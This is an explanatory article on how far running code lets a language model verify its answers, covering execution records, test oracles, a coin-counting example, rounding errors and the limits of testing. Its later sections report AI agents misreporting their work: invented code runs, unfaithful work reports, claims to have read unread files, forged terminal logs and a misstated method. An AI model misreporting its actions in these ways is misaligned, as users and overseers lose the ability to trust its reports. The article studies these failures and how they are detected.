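# Can a language model that runs code verify its own answers?

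## What running code shows, and what verifying an answer requires

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it answers a sum the same way it writes a sentence, one fragment at a time, without a separate calculator. A *code-running model* is a language model that can write a program, have a computer run it, and read the output before answering. When it repeats this over many steps, people usually call it an agent.

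A model that can run programs can test an answer before offering it. Running a program establishes something quite firmly, but something narrower than the correctness of the answer. Many people nonetheless treat an answer tested this way as verified. The difference matters to anyone who consults or maintains a *reference corpus*, a collection that people or machines treat as reliable, such as an encyclopedia, a question-and-answer site or a dataset of answers.

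### From a question to an output

Lin and Xu (2025) formally describe the basic cycle in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. The model writes text that the surrounding software recognises as a request to run code. An interpreter, the program that carries out Python instructions, runs the code and returns an output. The model then continues writing with that output added to its input. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) adds that each new piece of code depends on the question and everything written so far, including earlier outputs, so the result of one run can change what the model tries next.

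Commercial systems follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Code execution tool*, Claude first judges whether code would help. It answers simple arithmetic and well-known facts directly, though a developer can request a run in a borderline case with a phrase such as "run code to verify this". If code would help, Claude writes a Python file and runs it in a sandbox, which keeps the program from reaching anything outside it. Anthropic's sandbox has Python 3.11, one processor, five gibibytes of memory and no internet connection. Claude then receives the printed output, any error messages, and a return code, which is 0 if the command succeeded and another number if it failed.

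"Succeeded" here means only that the code ran. *Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's equivalent documentation, uses the word in the same way when it lists, among the tool's uses, that a model can keep rewriting code that fails to run "until it succeeds".

### What the record of a run establishes

The log of such a run is an *execution record*. It establishes that program *P*, on input *x*, in environment *E*, printed output *y*. The environment includes the version of Python, the installed libraries, the clock and the source of random numbers, and changing any of these can change the output. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude saves a random number to a file and later squares it. The record of that run is valid, even though a second run would print a different number.

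If a program has no such dependence, anyone who keeps *P*, *x* and *E* can repeat the run and should get *y* again. Reasoning written in prose can't be rerun in this way. The record also includes the program, so a reader can check it for mistakes. The record has to be the log that the sandbox returned, because what the model later writes about the run is ordinary model output and may differ from the log. But the record doesn't include what the person asking wanted to know, so it can't show whether *y* answers the question.

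### Ten collections and 128 sequences

How many different collections of 1-, 2- and 5-cent coins are worth 10 cents? The answer is 10. Here is a short program that a model might plausibly write for it:

```
ways = [1] + [0] * 10
for total in range(1, 11):
    for coin in (1, 2, 5):
        if coin <= total:
            ways[total] += ways[total - coin]
print(ways[10])
```

The program works upwards from 1 cent. For each total, it subtracts each possible last coin (1, 2 or 5 cents), looks up the number of ways to make what remains, and adds these numbers up. It runs without raising an error and prints 128.

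The trouble is the word "last". A collection has no last coin. The program counts ordered sequences, so a 5 followed by a 2, a 2 and a 1 counts separately from a 2 followed by a 5, a 2 and a 1, although the same four coins lie on the table. Both counts fit in one table:

| 5-cent coins | 2-cent coins | 1-cent coins | Orders in which they can come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
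| 0 | 2 | 6 | 28 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 35 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **10 collections** | | | **128 sequences** |

Both numbers appear in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue mathematicians use to look up sequences of whole numbers. OEIS's *A000115* lists the unordered counts and gives a formula, (*n* + 4)² / 20 rounded to the nearest whole number. For *n* = 10 that is 9.8, which rounds to 10. Baltic's (2003) *Number of compositions (ordered partitions) of n* lists the ordered counts, each of which is the sum of the counts for totals smaller by 1, 2 and 5. For 10 cents the sum is 75 + 44 + 9 = 128. The program above uses the same rule, so it correctly counts the ordered ways to make 10 cents, but the question asks for the unordered ones.

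Swapping the two `for` lines makes the program print 10, because it then processes all the 1-cent coins before the 2-cent coins and never counts the same collection in two different orders. The return code is 0 with either loop order.

### What counts as right

The program and its output alone are not enough to show that 128 is wrong. A *specification* states what counts as a correct answer or a correct program, in words or in a formal language. A *test oracle* is whatever is used to decide whether an output is right, such as an expected value, a reference program or a rule. In a 1981 passage reproduced on DevelopSense, a website on software testing, the computer scientist William Howden wrote that testing requires an "external mechanism" for checking output. His examples included tables, hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of requirements.

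*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle *D* as a function that takes what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true or false, though it may give no verdict in some cases. An imaginary "ground truth" oracle *G* always gives a verdict and is always right. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*D* implies *G*), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (*G* implies *D*). An unsound oracle can accept a wrong answer, a *false acceptance*, and an incomplete one can reject a correct answer, a *false rejection*. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the older names "miss" and "false alarm" for these errors, and treats every practical oracle as a useful but fallible aid to judgment.

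Barr and colleagues say that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that nobody has access to *G* outside trivial cases. The coin question is one such case because a patient reader can check the table by hand, which makes it a useful example.

A bare sandbox does contain a kind of oracle. Barr and colleagues call an oracle "implicit" if it detects only obvious faults, such as a crash. An implicit oracle is easy to apply because it needs no knowledge of what the program is for, but it is unsound because it accepts wrong answers, such as 128, that come with no obvious fault.

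### Four different claims

When someone reports that a model "ran the code and it works", at least four claims may be in play.

The weakest is that the program ran without error. The execution record settles this.

A stronger claim is that the program passed some tests, meaning that an oracle accepted its output on particular inputs. The strength of this evidence depends on the inputs and the oracle. If someone tests the coin program on totals of 1 and 2 cents, where the right answers are 1 and 2, it passes both tests because there are as many collections as sequences for those totals. The counts first differ at 3 cents, where there are 2 collections and 3 sequences. No finite set of tests covers every input, though well-chosen tests can cover a good deal.

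A further claim is that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. Whether the coin program does depends on the specification. If the specification is "count the ordered sequences of coins with a given total", the program meets it.

Last comes the claim that the output answers the question, which is the only one of the four that the person asking cares about.

These claims don't quite form a sequence in which each one requires the one before. A program that only prints 10 gives the right answer to the coin question but would be useless as a general coin counter. A program could also print the correct answer, 10, and then crash while closing a file, producing a non-zero return code. Evidence for one claim usually makes the others more likely but does not prove them.

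Software engineers have long used separate words for checking that a program meets its specification (verification) and checking that it answers the question (validation). The usual source is Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reports Boehm's question for verification as "am I building the product right?" and for validation as "am I building the right product?" NASA's handbook for software engineers describes validation as making sure that "the right behaviors have been defined." By this usage, the coin program could pass verification against a specification about sequences but would fail validation. Everyday speech doesn't make this distinction, so someone who hears that an answer has been "verified" will assume both. Running the program, even with tests, is mostly evidence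 of whether it was built right.

### The steps between "it ran" and "it is right"

It takes several steps to get from "the code ran without errors" to "the answer is correct", and nearly all of them can go wrong in the coin question.

1. *The model reads the question as the asker meant it.* Here it took "collections" to mean sequences.
2. *It turns that reading into a specification exact enough to program.* Must a collection include every kind of coin? If so, the answer is 2.
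3. *The right inputs go in.* Leave out the 5-cent coin and the count of collections is 6.
4. *The program does what the specification requires on those inputs.* A loop that stops one short might return the count for 9 cents, which is 8.
5. *The sandbox carries out the program faithfully.* This seldom fails outright, though a missing library or a time limit can stop a run, and rounding can spoil a long calculation.
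6. *The model reads the output correctly and reports it.* A program that printed both counts would leave room to copy the wrong one.

An execution record is direct evidence that the program ran as written. It also gives indirect evidence about the inputs and the program itself, since it preserves both for inspection. It does not include the model's interpretation of the question or most of the specification, which often exists only as a sentence or two of the model's reasoning.

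Small doubts add up along such a chain. Suppose, for example, that each of the six steps holds 95 times in 100, given that the earlier ones held. All six then hold about 74 times in 100, though two errors can occasionally cancel out. Near-certainty about the run adds little confidence in the answer if the reading of the question is doubtful. If the answer is added to a reference corpus, later readers must also understand the stored question in the sense in which the model answered it.

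### The case for execution

The faithful run is often the weakest item on that list for a model working without tools. The best evidence comes from an experiment that isolates it.

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and route planning. They compared three ways of solving each problem. In the first, the model reasoned in words and was right 17.2% of the time. In the second, it wrote a Python program and worked out in text what the program would print, and was right 17.4% of the time. In the third, the researchers ran that same program, which gave the right answer 48.8% of the time. Since the program was identical in the last two conditions, the 31-point gap between them comes from execution, not from any benefit of thinking in code.

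The researchers also split that gap into its parts. Let *C* be the event that the program, when run, gives the right answer. Let *e* be the share of those cases in which the model's simulation goes wrong, and let *r* be the share of the remaining cases in which the simulation is right anyway. Then

advantage of running = Pr(*C*) · *e* − Pr(not *C*) · *r*.

The measured values were 33.1% for the first product and 1.6% for the second. Models often reached a wrong answer when they traced a correct program without running it, and they rarely reached the right answer by tracing an incorrect one.

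The benefit of running code varied by task. On the hardest optimisation problems, accuracy rose from 16.8% with simulation to 69.7% with execution, but on ten of the 40 tasks all three methods scored zero. The benefit was also smaller for newer models. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 rose from 41.4% to 54.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 73.4% to 77.5%, though the Opus figures are based on only 158 and 138 scored answers. Better models seem to need the interpreter less for problems of this size.

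Lin and Xu's theoretical argument about size uses an idealised hash function, a scrambling rule whose output nobody can predict without computing it. A model with a tool can compute the *m*-bit output, while a model without one has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Real questions are rarely that extreme, so Lin and Xu add a more practical point about length. A loop over ten million cases takes a few dozen tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as a program, but an impossible number if the model has to write out every case. For any limit on text, some problems are so big that only the solution using the tool fits.

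One experiment gave two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. The version with a Python interpreter solved 15.4% of the full set that the plain version never solved, while the plain version solved 1.8% that the other never did. The version with the interpreter had also had extra training, so the interpreter probably does not explain the whole difference. A problem counted as solved if any attempt matched the answer key, so the experiment measured whether the model could produce a correct answer, not whether it could identify one without the key.

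Another advantage of running code is that the output depends on the program and the machine, not on the model's prediction, so it can reveal a mistake that rereading would have missed. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence of this. GPT-4 scored 42.2% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 69.7% with a code interpreter. When the interpreter version was restricted to a single block of code, it scored only 6.9 points higher than with no code. Much of the remaining gain came with repeated runs, in which the model could revise its approach after an error message or an implausible number. Lin and Xu describe similar behavior in their own model, which guessed from a simple case that a constant was √3, tried other cases numerically, and only then attempted a proof.

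However, an output can reveal a mistake only if it looks wrong. A count of −3 collections is obviously wrong, but 128 is plausible if the model has interpreted the problem as counting sequences. Zhou and colleagues noted that this kind of debugging checks the steps of the code but not the reasoning or the final answer. Among the failed runs that Tong and colleagues recorded, 9% had syntax errors, 12% crashed while running and 9% ran out of time. The other 70% finished normally and returned a wrong answer with no error message. Tong and colleagues attributed many of these wrong answers to the specification built into the program rather than to the machine that ran it.

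## How a program that runs can answer the wrong question

A program can finish normally but give a wrong answer because the model misread the question, the program didn't search far enough, its arithmetic was wrong, or there was a problem with the files or libraries it used. Sometimes the output is right and the model misreports it.

### The right program for another question

The coin program printed 128 because the model treated "collections" as sequences. Running it again, or translating it faithfully into another programming language, would give the same answer. The program would also pass tests that the model wrote from the same interpretation, and even a machine-checked proof can prove a slightly different statement from the one the asker meant. To notice the mistake, someone has to reread the question and work out a small case by hand, such as 3 cents, the smallest amount for which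 the numbers of collections and sequences differ.

Models often mistake a question for a more familiar version of it and answer that instead. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They collected 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science, had models write a Python function for each, and graded what the interpreter returned. In some problems, they changed one condition so that the usual method no longer applied, and calculated beforehand the number a model would get if it used that method anyway.

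Several models returned exactly the predicted numbers. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations did so (a configuration is a model with extended reasoning on or off). Their programs correctly carried out a method that the question had ruled out. The matching numbers are better evidence of this than a count of wrong answers, because an arithmetic error would be unlikely to give the same value. Among altered problems whose originals a model had solved, the failure rate ranged from 3% to 36%, and weaker models generally did worse.

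### A search that stopped too soon

Some questions are about infinitely many cases, but a program can check only finitely many. Suppose each positive whole number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. (The number 1 has none, so its value is +1.) Let *L*(*n*) be the sum of these values from 1 to *n*. For *n* = 1 to 10, the sums are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, −1 and 0. One such question is whether *L*(*n*) ever rises above 0 again.

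The claim that the sum never becomes positive is known as Pólya's conjecture, after the mathematician George Pólya, who wrote about the sum in 1919. Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff recount the attempts to check it in *Sign Changes in Sums of the Liouville Function*. Pólya checked up to about 1,500, Gupta reached 20,000 in 1940, and Lehmer later reached 600,000, all without finding an exception. In 1958 Haselgrove proved that the sum becomes positive infinitely often, but his proof did not identify a specific number where this happens. Lehman found one in 1960, and in 1980 Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257, which means Lehmer's search had covered less than 0.1% of the range needed to find an exception.

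A model asked about this sum might well write a loop that checks *n* up to a million and prints "no counterexample found". That output would be true and would support the claim that *L*(*n*) stays at or below 0 for *n* from 2 to 1,000,000, but the model would be wrong to extend that claim to every *n*.

A longer run would have settled this question, because a billion cases is not many for a modern computer and one correctly computed counterexample disproves the conjecture. But nobody knows beforehand how long a run needs to be. Borwein and colleagues also studied a related sum, in which each value is divided by its number before being added. That sum stays positive until *n* = 72,185,376,951,205, and their search took about two and a half years of processor time, spread over many machines.

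Haselgrove's disproof was also partly a computation. It used the first 649 zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, to calculate a quantity of about 0.00495. Ingham proved that if this quantity is positive anywhere, *L*(*n*) is positive infinitely often. A finite calculation can therefore settle a claim about infinitely many numbers when a theorem connects the two, but there is no such theorem for the loop up to a million.

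### Three precisions, one wrong number

Computers usually store numbers that aren't whole in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. In the 1980s Siegfried Rump, a specialist in reliable computation, constructed an expression to show how badly this can go:

*f* = 333.75*b*⁶ + *a*²(11*a*²*b*² − *b*⁶ − 121*b*⁴ − 2) + 5.5*b*⁸ + *a*/(2*b*), with *a* = 77617 and *b* = 33096.

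Rump (2010) reports that an IBM S/370 mainframe gave 1.172603 with about 8 digits of precision, 1.1726039400531 with about 17, and 1.172603940053178 with about 34. The true value is about −0.8274, so all three results had the wrong sign.

A little algebra gives the exact answer. Write *u* for *b*². The two inputs satisfy *a*² = 5.5*u* + 1, since 6,024,398,689 = 5.5 × 1,095,345,216 + 1. Substituting this into the second term gives

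(5.5*u* + 1)(−*u*³ − 60.5*u*² + 11*u* − 2) = −5.5*u*⁴ − 333.75*u*³ − 2.

The first and third terms of the expression, 333.75*u*³ and 5.5*u*⁴, cancel everything here except the −2, so *f* is exactly *a*/(2*b*) − 2 = −54767/66192.

The cancelling quantities have 37 digits, and even the highest precision kept only about 34. The −2 affects only the last digit, so rounding removed it. On that machine the large terms happened to cancel to exactly 0 in all three precisions, leaving *a*/(2*b*), which is 1.1726.

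All three runs used the same formula and left out the same −2, so they computed *a*/(2*b*) instead of the intended quantity. Each increase in precision confirmed the earlier digits and added more correct digits of *a*/(2*b*), which would have reassured someone comparing the outputs. Agreement between runs is evidence for an answer only to the extent that a mistake in one run would probably not recur in the others.

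On newer machines, the same expression no longer gives answers that agree. Cook (2019) evaluated it in C++ and got about −1.86 × 10³⁰ in single precision, −1.18 × 10²¹ in double and 1.1726 in quadruple. Python's ordinary floating-point numbers give the double-precision result, so a model that ran the expression today would get a strange number that it could investigate. But wrong answers don't always look strange. Rump also gives a shorter expression that, on modern hardware, produces wrong answers that agree with each other, as the original did on older machines.

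The remedy is easy for a model that suspects rounding. Python can calculate with exact fractions:

```
from fractions import Fraction as F
a, b = F(77617), F(33096)
print(F(1335, 4)*b**6 + a**2*(11*a**2*b**2 - b**6 - 121*b**4 - 2)
      + F(11, 2)*b**8 + a/(2*b))
```

This prints −54767/66192. Most calculations don't need such care. Rump cites the numerical analyst William Kahan's view that numerical errors are too rare to worry about all the time, yet too common to ignore.

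Even without rounding error, a program can solve the wrong equation. Rump also describes an equation for the temperature of a heated metal band, which a computer can solve only after replacing the continuous band with a grid of points. A method with rigorous error bounds confirmed a solution for one such grid, but that solution is lopsided, and theory shows that the solution for the continuous band must be symmetric. The computer had solved the grid equation correctly, but the result was far from a solution of the original equation.

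### What surrounds the program

A program also depends on files, libraries and services that the question never mentions. Suppose that the coin program, with its loops in the right order, reads the coin values from a file:

```
try:
    coins = read_coins("coins.csv")
except Exception:
    coins = [1, 2]
```

The `except` line catches any error and substitutes a default list. If the file is missing from the sandbox, the program continues without the 5-cent coin, prints 6, and exits with return code 0. If someone later adds a 10-cent coin to the file, the same program prints 11. It prints no warning in either case, and a reader who has only the program and its output can't tell which list it used.

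Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a real case of silent loss. A user reported that a server was failing because its database tables didn't exist. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and announced that this "ensures tables exist". After a restart, the user saw the same errors. The calls had run but created no tables, because the routine discarded every chunk of SQL (the language of database commands) that began with a comment, and every chunk did.

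In another case, an agent pushed a repair to a live service and reported the service "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it was for an older version of the code, which was still running. The record showed which version had been checked, but to catch the mistake, someone had to compare that version with the one containing the repair.

Changes in library versions often cause more obvious failures. Takagi, Yamauchi and Kumagai (2023), in *Towards Autonomous Hypothesis Verification via Language Models with Minimal Guidance*, had GPT-4 write programs to test its own research ideas. They counted 20 errors connected with OpenAI's programming interface, and most disappeared after GPT-4 saw the error message and revised the code. A library update that changes a default setting is harder to notice, because the program still runs but gives a different number.

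### From the output to the report

The person asking usually reads the model's account of a run without opening the log. In 2025 Transluce, a research organisation, reported an extreme case of a false account, in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often told users that it had run Python code although it had no tool to run code.

More recent measurements suggest that wholly invented runs are now uncommon in at least some settings. Ran and colleagues searched their models' answers for descriptions of runs that had never happened, and experts confirmed ten. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a specialised family of models, two from the fairly small Qwen-3.6-27B, and none from the leading models. The search looked for telltale wording and would miss inventions phrased differently, so ten is best read as a minimum.

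The leading models did misdescribe calculations they had carried out. One problem asked how a plume of pollution spreads on an overcast night and required Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, used Briggs's coefficients instead but wrote that it had used Turner's. A reader could spot the substitution only by checking the program.

Such slips are common in everyday programming. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 agent reports from real sessions and compared them with the records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. Many reports contain several claims, and an unsupported claim may still be true, so 37% is not the share of agents' claims that are false.

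In one of their cases, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors, and filtered the output to keep only lines containing "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, so the output was accurate but didn't support the agent's conclusion. A later check found a formatting error.

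Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a related habit in twelve recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They asked the agents to review sets of files, then checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. These figures concern reading files, so they are only indirect evidence about claims to have run code, but they show that current models still misstate their own actions even when those actions are logged.

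Occasionally the evidence itself is false. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by coding assistants, lists 86 incidents in which an assistant claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and another 53 in which an assistant forged evidence, such as terminal logs.

Genuine records make misreports easier to find. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log of the work behind it. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct.

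### When no program is right yet

In the coin question, the word "collections" means that order doesn't matter. If the question were "How many ways are there to make 10 cents?", it would be *underspecified*, because order might or might not matter. The answer could be 10 if order is ignored or 128 if it counts, and neither program is wrong until someone chooses a reading. A model can ask which reading the person wants, or run both programs and give each number with its assumption. Running both takes almost no compute, but it can't show which reading the person had in mind.

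Written specifications have the same problem. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models the description of a function from jansson, an open-source library for handling data. The description said that the function returns the number of elements in an object, or 0 if it receives something else. All three models wrote code that returned 0 in that case, as described, but the human programmer's version returned −1. The models' code had other faults and would not compile. Even without those faults, it would fail a test based on the human's code, while the human's code would fail a test based on the description. Only the library's maintainers can decide which behavior they want.

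A subtler problem is that a program has to replace vague words with something it can measure. In one trial by Takagi and colleagues, GPT-4 tested whether adding "Provide a one-word answer" to a question would stop a model from padding its replies with irrelevant text. Its plan described the desired replies as "concise", and its program counted their words and reported the idea as supported if more than half were short enough. A short reply can still be irrelevant, however. Word count was a reasonable measure, but by choosing it GPT-4 also decided what the question meant, and it did so inside the code, where few readers would look.

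Benchmarks tend to leave out questions with several defensible answers. Ran and colleagues discarded such problems, though they acknowledge that many real quantitative problems in their field are like this. GPT-5.5's score of 97.6% on their main set is impressive, but the ambiguity had already been removed from those questions.

### How much of an answer can run

Questions also differ in how much of the answer a program can produce.

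When the answer is a *computed number*, such as the coin count, the program can produce nearly all of it. Once the interpretation of the question and the inputs are fixed, only calculation remains.

When the answer is a *code fix*, a developer can run the old version to reproduce the fault and the new version to see if the fault has gone. This gives strong evidence about the conditions tested, but weaker evidence about the conditions in which people will use the program. One agent studied by Yang and colleagues rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup and tested it with a stand-in for the real application. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung when the user tried it with the real application. A fix can also address the wrong problem. Chong and colleagues list "fixing the wrong thing" among the main reasons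 why models' changes failed a project's tests.

A program can test some parts of a *design recommendation* but not others. Suppose a team asks which of two databases it should use. A program can time both on a recorded day's traffic, measure their memory use and show that one loses data when the power fails. Those results may rule out an option, but they can't establish that next year's traffic will resemble the recorded day, or how much speed the team should give up for a system its staff already understand. If the team states its priorities as numerical weights, a program can calculate which database scores higher, but the weights are still the team's judgment.

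In one task, Smyth and colleagues ask an agent whether a payments service is ready for release. This shows another imbalance, because one reproducible, serious defect may be enough to justify "no", while "yes" requires the agent to have checked everywhere a serious defect could be. For a "yes", the company must also accept the remaining risk, and the agent can't determine how much risk is acceptable by running code.

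An *explanation of why something happened* is even harder to verify, because a run records what happened under certain conditions, while an explanation also involves what would have happened under others. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an application played no sound. The agent blamed one component of the audio system, claiming that it produced a stream with no audio, and wrote a replacement. The replacement built successfully, which showed that the code compiled but didn't explain the missing sound. Later, bypassing a larger part of the audio system restored the sound, but that part contained several components, and any of them could have been at fault.

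A better experiment would change only the suspected component. If the sound repeatedly returns with the replacement and disappears when the old component goes back in, that is good evidence that the old component causes the silence in this setup. It doesn't show why the component fails or whether it would fail on another machine.

Running code is often better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. In one case, an agent said a message was missing because a tool never prints it in trial mode. The user then produced a trial run that contained the message, which disproved the explanation but left the missing message unexplained. When a fault occurred only once, on a server whose state nobody saved, reproducing it shows only that the proposed cause could have produced it. Finding out whether it did that day requires evidence from the time, such as old logs and the recollections of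 the people involved.

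## What passing a finite set of tests establishes

A test runs a program on one input and compares its output with the correct one. The coin program that counts sequences passes the tests for 1 and 2 cents and first fails at 3 cents.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often a wrong program would pass too. Suppose someone thinks a program is equally likely to count collections or sequences. Both kinds pass at 1 and 2 cents, so those two passes leave the odds unchanged, while a pass at 3 cents rules out sequences altogether. In general, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by

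Pr(pass, if correct) / Pr(pass, if wrong).

If correct programs pass a set of tests 95% of the time and wrong ones pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the odds that a program is correct from even to 9.5 to 1. That is good evidence, and much stronger than knowing only that the program finished. But the 10% is hard to estimate because it depends on which mistakes the programmer was likely to make. The same tests might catch nearly every coding slip but miss every error that comes from misreading the question.

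### Why tests seldom amount to a proof

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but can never "show their absence". His argument concerned a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who tests the circuit without looking at its structure can therefore try only a negligible fraction of them, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to reason about the circuit's structure.

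Dijkstra knew that his remark has exceptions. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs is provably correct if it passes a test on every one of them. For example, if a question concerns only totals from 1 to 100 cents and the tester has a trustworthy list of the hundred counts, a hundred tests show whether a program is correct, provided it behaves the same way on every run.

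William Howden proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (1976) that when programs can have unlimited inputs, no general procedure, however long it runs, can take any program and its specification and produce a finite, reliable set of tests. A set is reliable if passing every test in it guarantees that the program is correct on every input. Such a set always exists, because one input on which the program fails is enough if the program is wrong, and any input will do if it is right. The difficulty is finding the set without already knowing whether the program is right.

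No procedure can produce a reliable finite set of tests for every program. For any program *Q*, we can write another program *P* that accepts a number *n*, runs *Q* for *n* steps, and prints 1 if *Q* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Suppose the specification requires 0 for every *n*. Then *P* is correct exactly when *Q* runs forever. Every run of *P* finishes, so if a procedure could produce a reliable finite set of tests for *P*, we could run them and learn whether *Q* ever stops. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general method can determine that.

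The argument covers all programs at once, but tests can establish more when the tester already knows something about the program. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of inputs can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known, finite set of candidates. The expected number of inputs is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates. For example, if the program must count either collections or sequences, the single test at 3 cents shows which one it counts.

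But the list of candidates has to be complete. The version of the coin program that omits the 5-cent coin when a file is missing also prints 2 for 3 cents, so it passes. Its first wrong output is for 5 cents, where it prints 3 instead of 4.

Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* makes the problem tractable with a different restriction. Its method tests only a program's control structure, and only if a finite-state machine can model that structure. Such a machine has a fixed list of states, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. A few sequences of coins and pushes check a two-state turnstile completely. But a turnstile with a hidden counter that jams it after the thousandth coin would also pass those tests, because it has more states than the tester assumed. Passing tests can therefore prove a program correct if the tester also has a true premise about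 what kind of program is being tested, which has to come from another source, such as reading the code.

### When nobody has the expected output

A tester also needs to know the right output for each test, and often nobody does. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) describes programs that are hard to test because people write them to find an answer they don't have. A model that writes a program to answer a new question has the same problem. The paper also includes cases in which the tester misunderstands the problem and so compares the output with the wrong specification, for example by taking "collections" to mean sequences.

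Testers have found ways to judge a program's output without knowing exactly what it should be. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the use of language models to judge test results, describes several, and the coin question shows how much they vary in strength.

An *assertion* checks a condition that the output must meet. For example, the number of collections can never fall as the total rises, because adding a 1-cent coin to each collection for one total gives a different collection for the next total. But the faulty program also meets this condition, because the number of sequences never falls either.

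In *differential testing*, the tester gives the same input to two programs written for the same job and looks into any difference between their outputs. If one program prints 10 and the other prints 128, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. If both programs are based on the same misreading of the task, both will print 128, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule that the results of related runs of one program should satisfy. Suppose the tester removes the 5-cent coin and counts the collections worth 10 cents again. This eliminates every collection with at least one 5-cent coin. Taking one such coin from each of these leaves the collections worth 5 cents, so the drop in the count for 10 cents must equal the original count for 5 cents. The correct program satisfies this relation, since the drop is 10 − 6 = 4 and its count for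 5 cents is also 4. The faulty program violates it, since the drop is 128 − 89 = 39 but its count for 5 cents is 9.

This relation exposes the fault even if nobody knows that the answer is 10. But only a tester who is thinking about collections would come up with it. The relation is false for sequences, so a tester who misread the question as being about sequences would probably conclude that the test was wrong.

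### What a clean run of random tests shows

Statistics can say something definite about a more modest question, which is how often a program goes wrong. Suppose that it gives a wrong output on a share *q* of the inputs it will meet in use. A tester draws *N* inputs independently and at random from that same mix, and has an oracle that recognises every wrong output. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *q*, so the fault survives all of them with probability

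(1 − *q*)ᴺ.

| Share of inputs with a wrong output | Survives 10 tests | Survives 100 tests | Survives 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A hundred random tests will almost certainly expose a fault that affects one input in ten, but about 90% of the time they will miss a fault that affects one input in a thousand.

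The same formula also gives the values of *q* that remain plausible after *N* tests without a failure. Setting (1 − *q*)ᴺ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*N*. This is the 95% upper bound, because a program with a larger share of wrong outputs would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The bound is about 3% after 100 tests without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000, but it never reaches zero. The probability that *q* is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good such programs usually are.

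Whether a tiny error rate is acceptable depends on the purpose. Pólya's conjecture fails for exactly one number from 2 to 906,150,257, which is 906,150,257 itself. A million random tests in that range would have about a 99.9% chance of all passing. A program that gave one wrong output in 906 million would be excellent for nearly any everyday use, but a single exception makes the conjecture false.

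The formula doesn't apply to hand-picked tests, and most tests are picked by hand. People tend to choose small numbers, round numbers and awkward cases such as zero, and a hundred of these are not a sample of the inputs the program will receive. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguish between testing to find failures, which requires unusual inputs, and testing to gain confidence, which requires inputs that resemble ordinary use. They argue that once a developer has fixed every fault the unusual inputs exposed, there is no reason to think that passing the same tests shows much more than that those faults are fixed. A developer who reports "all 100 tests pass" after such repairs can't claim the 3% bound.

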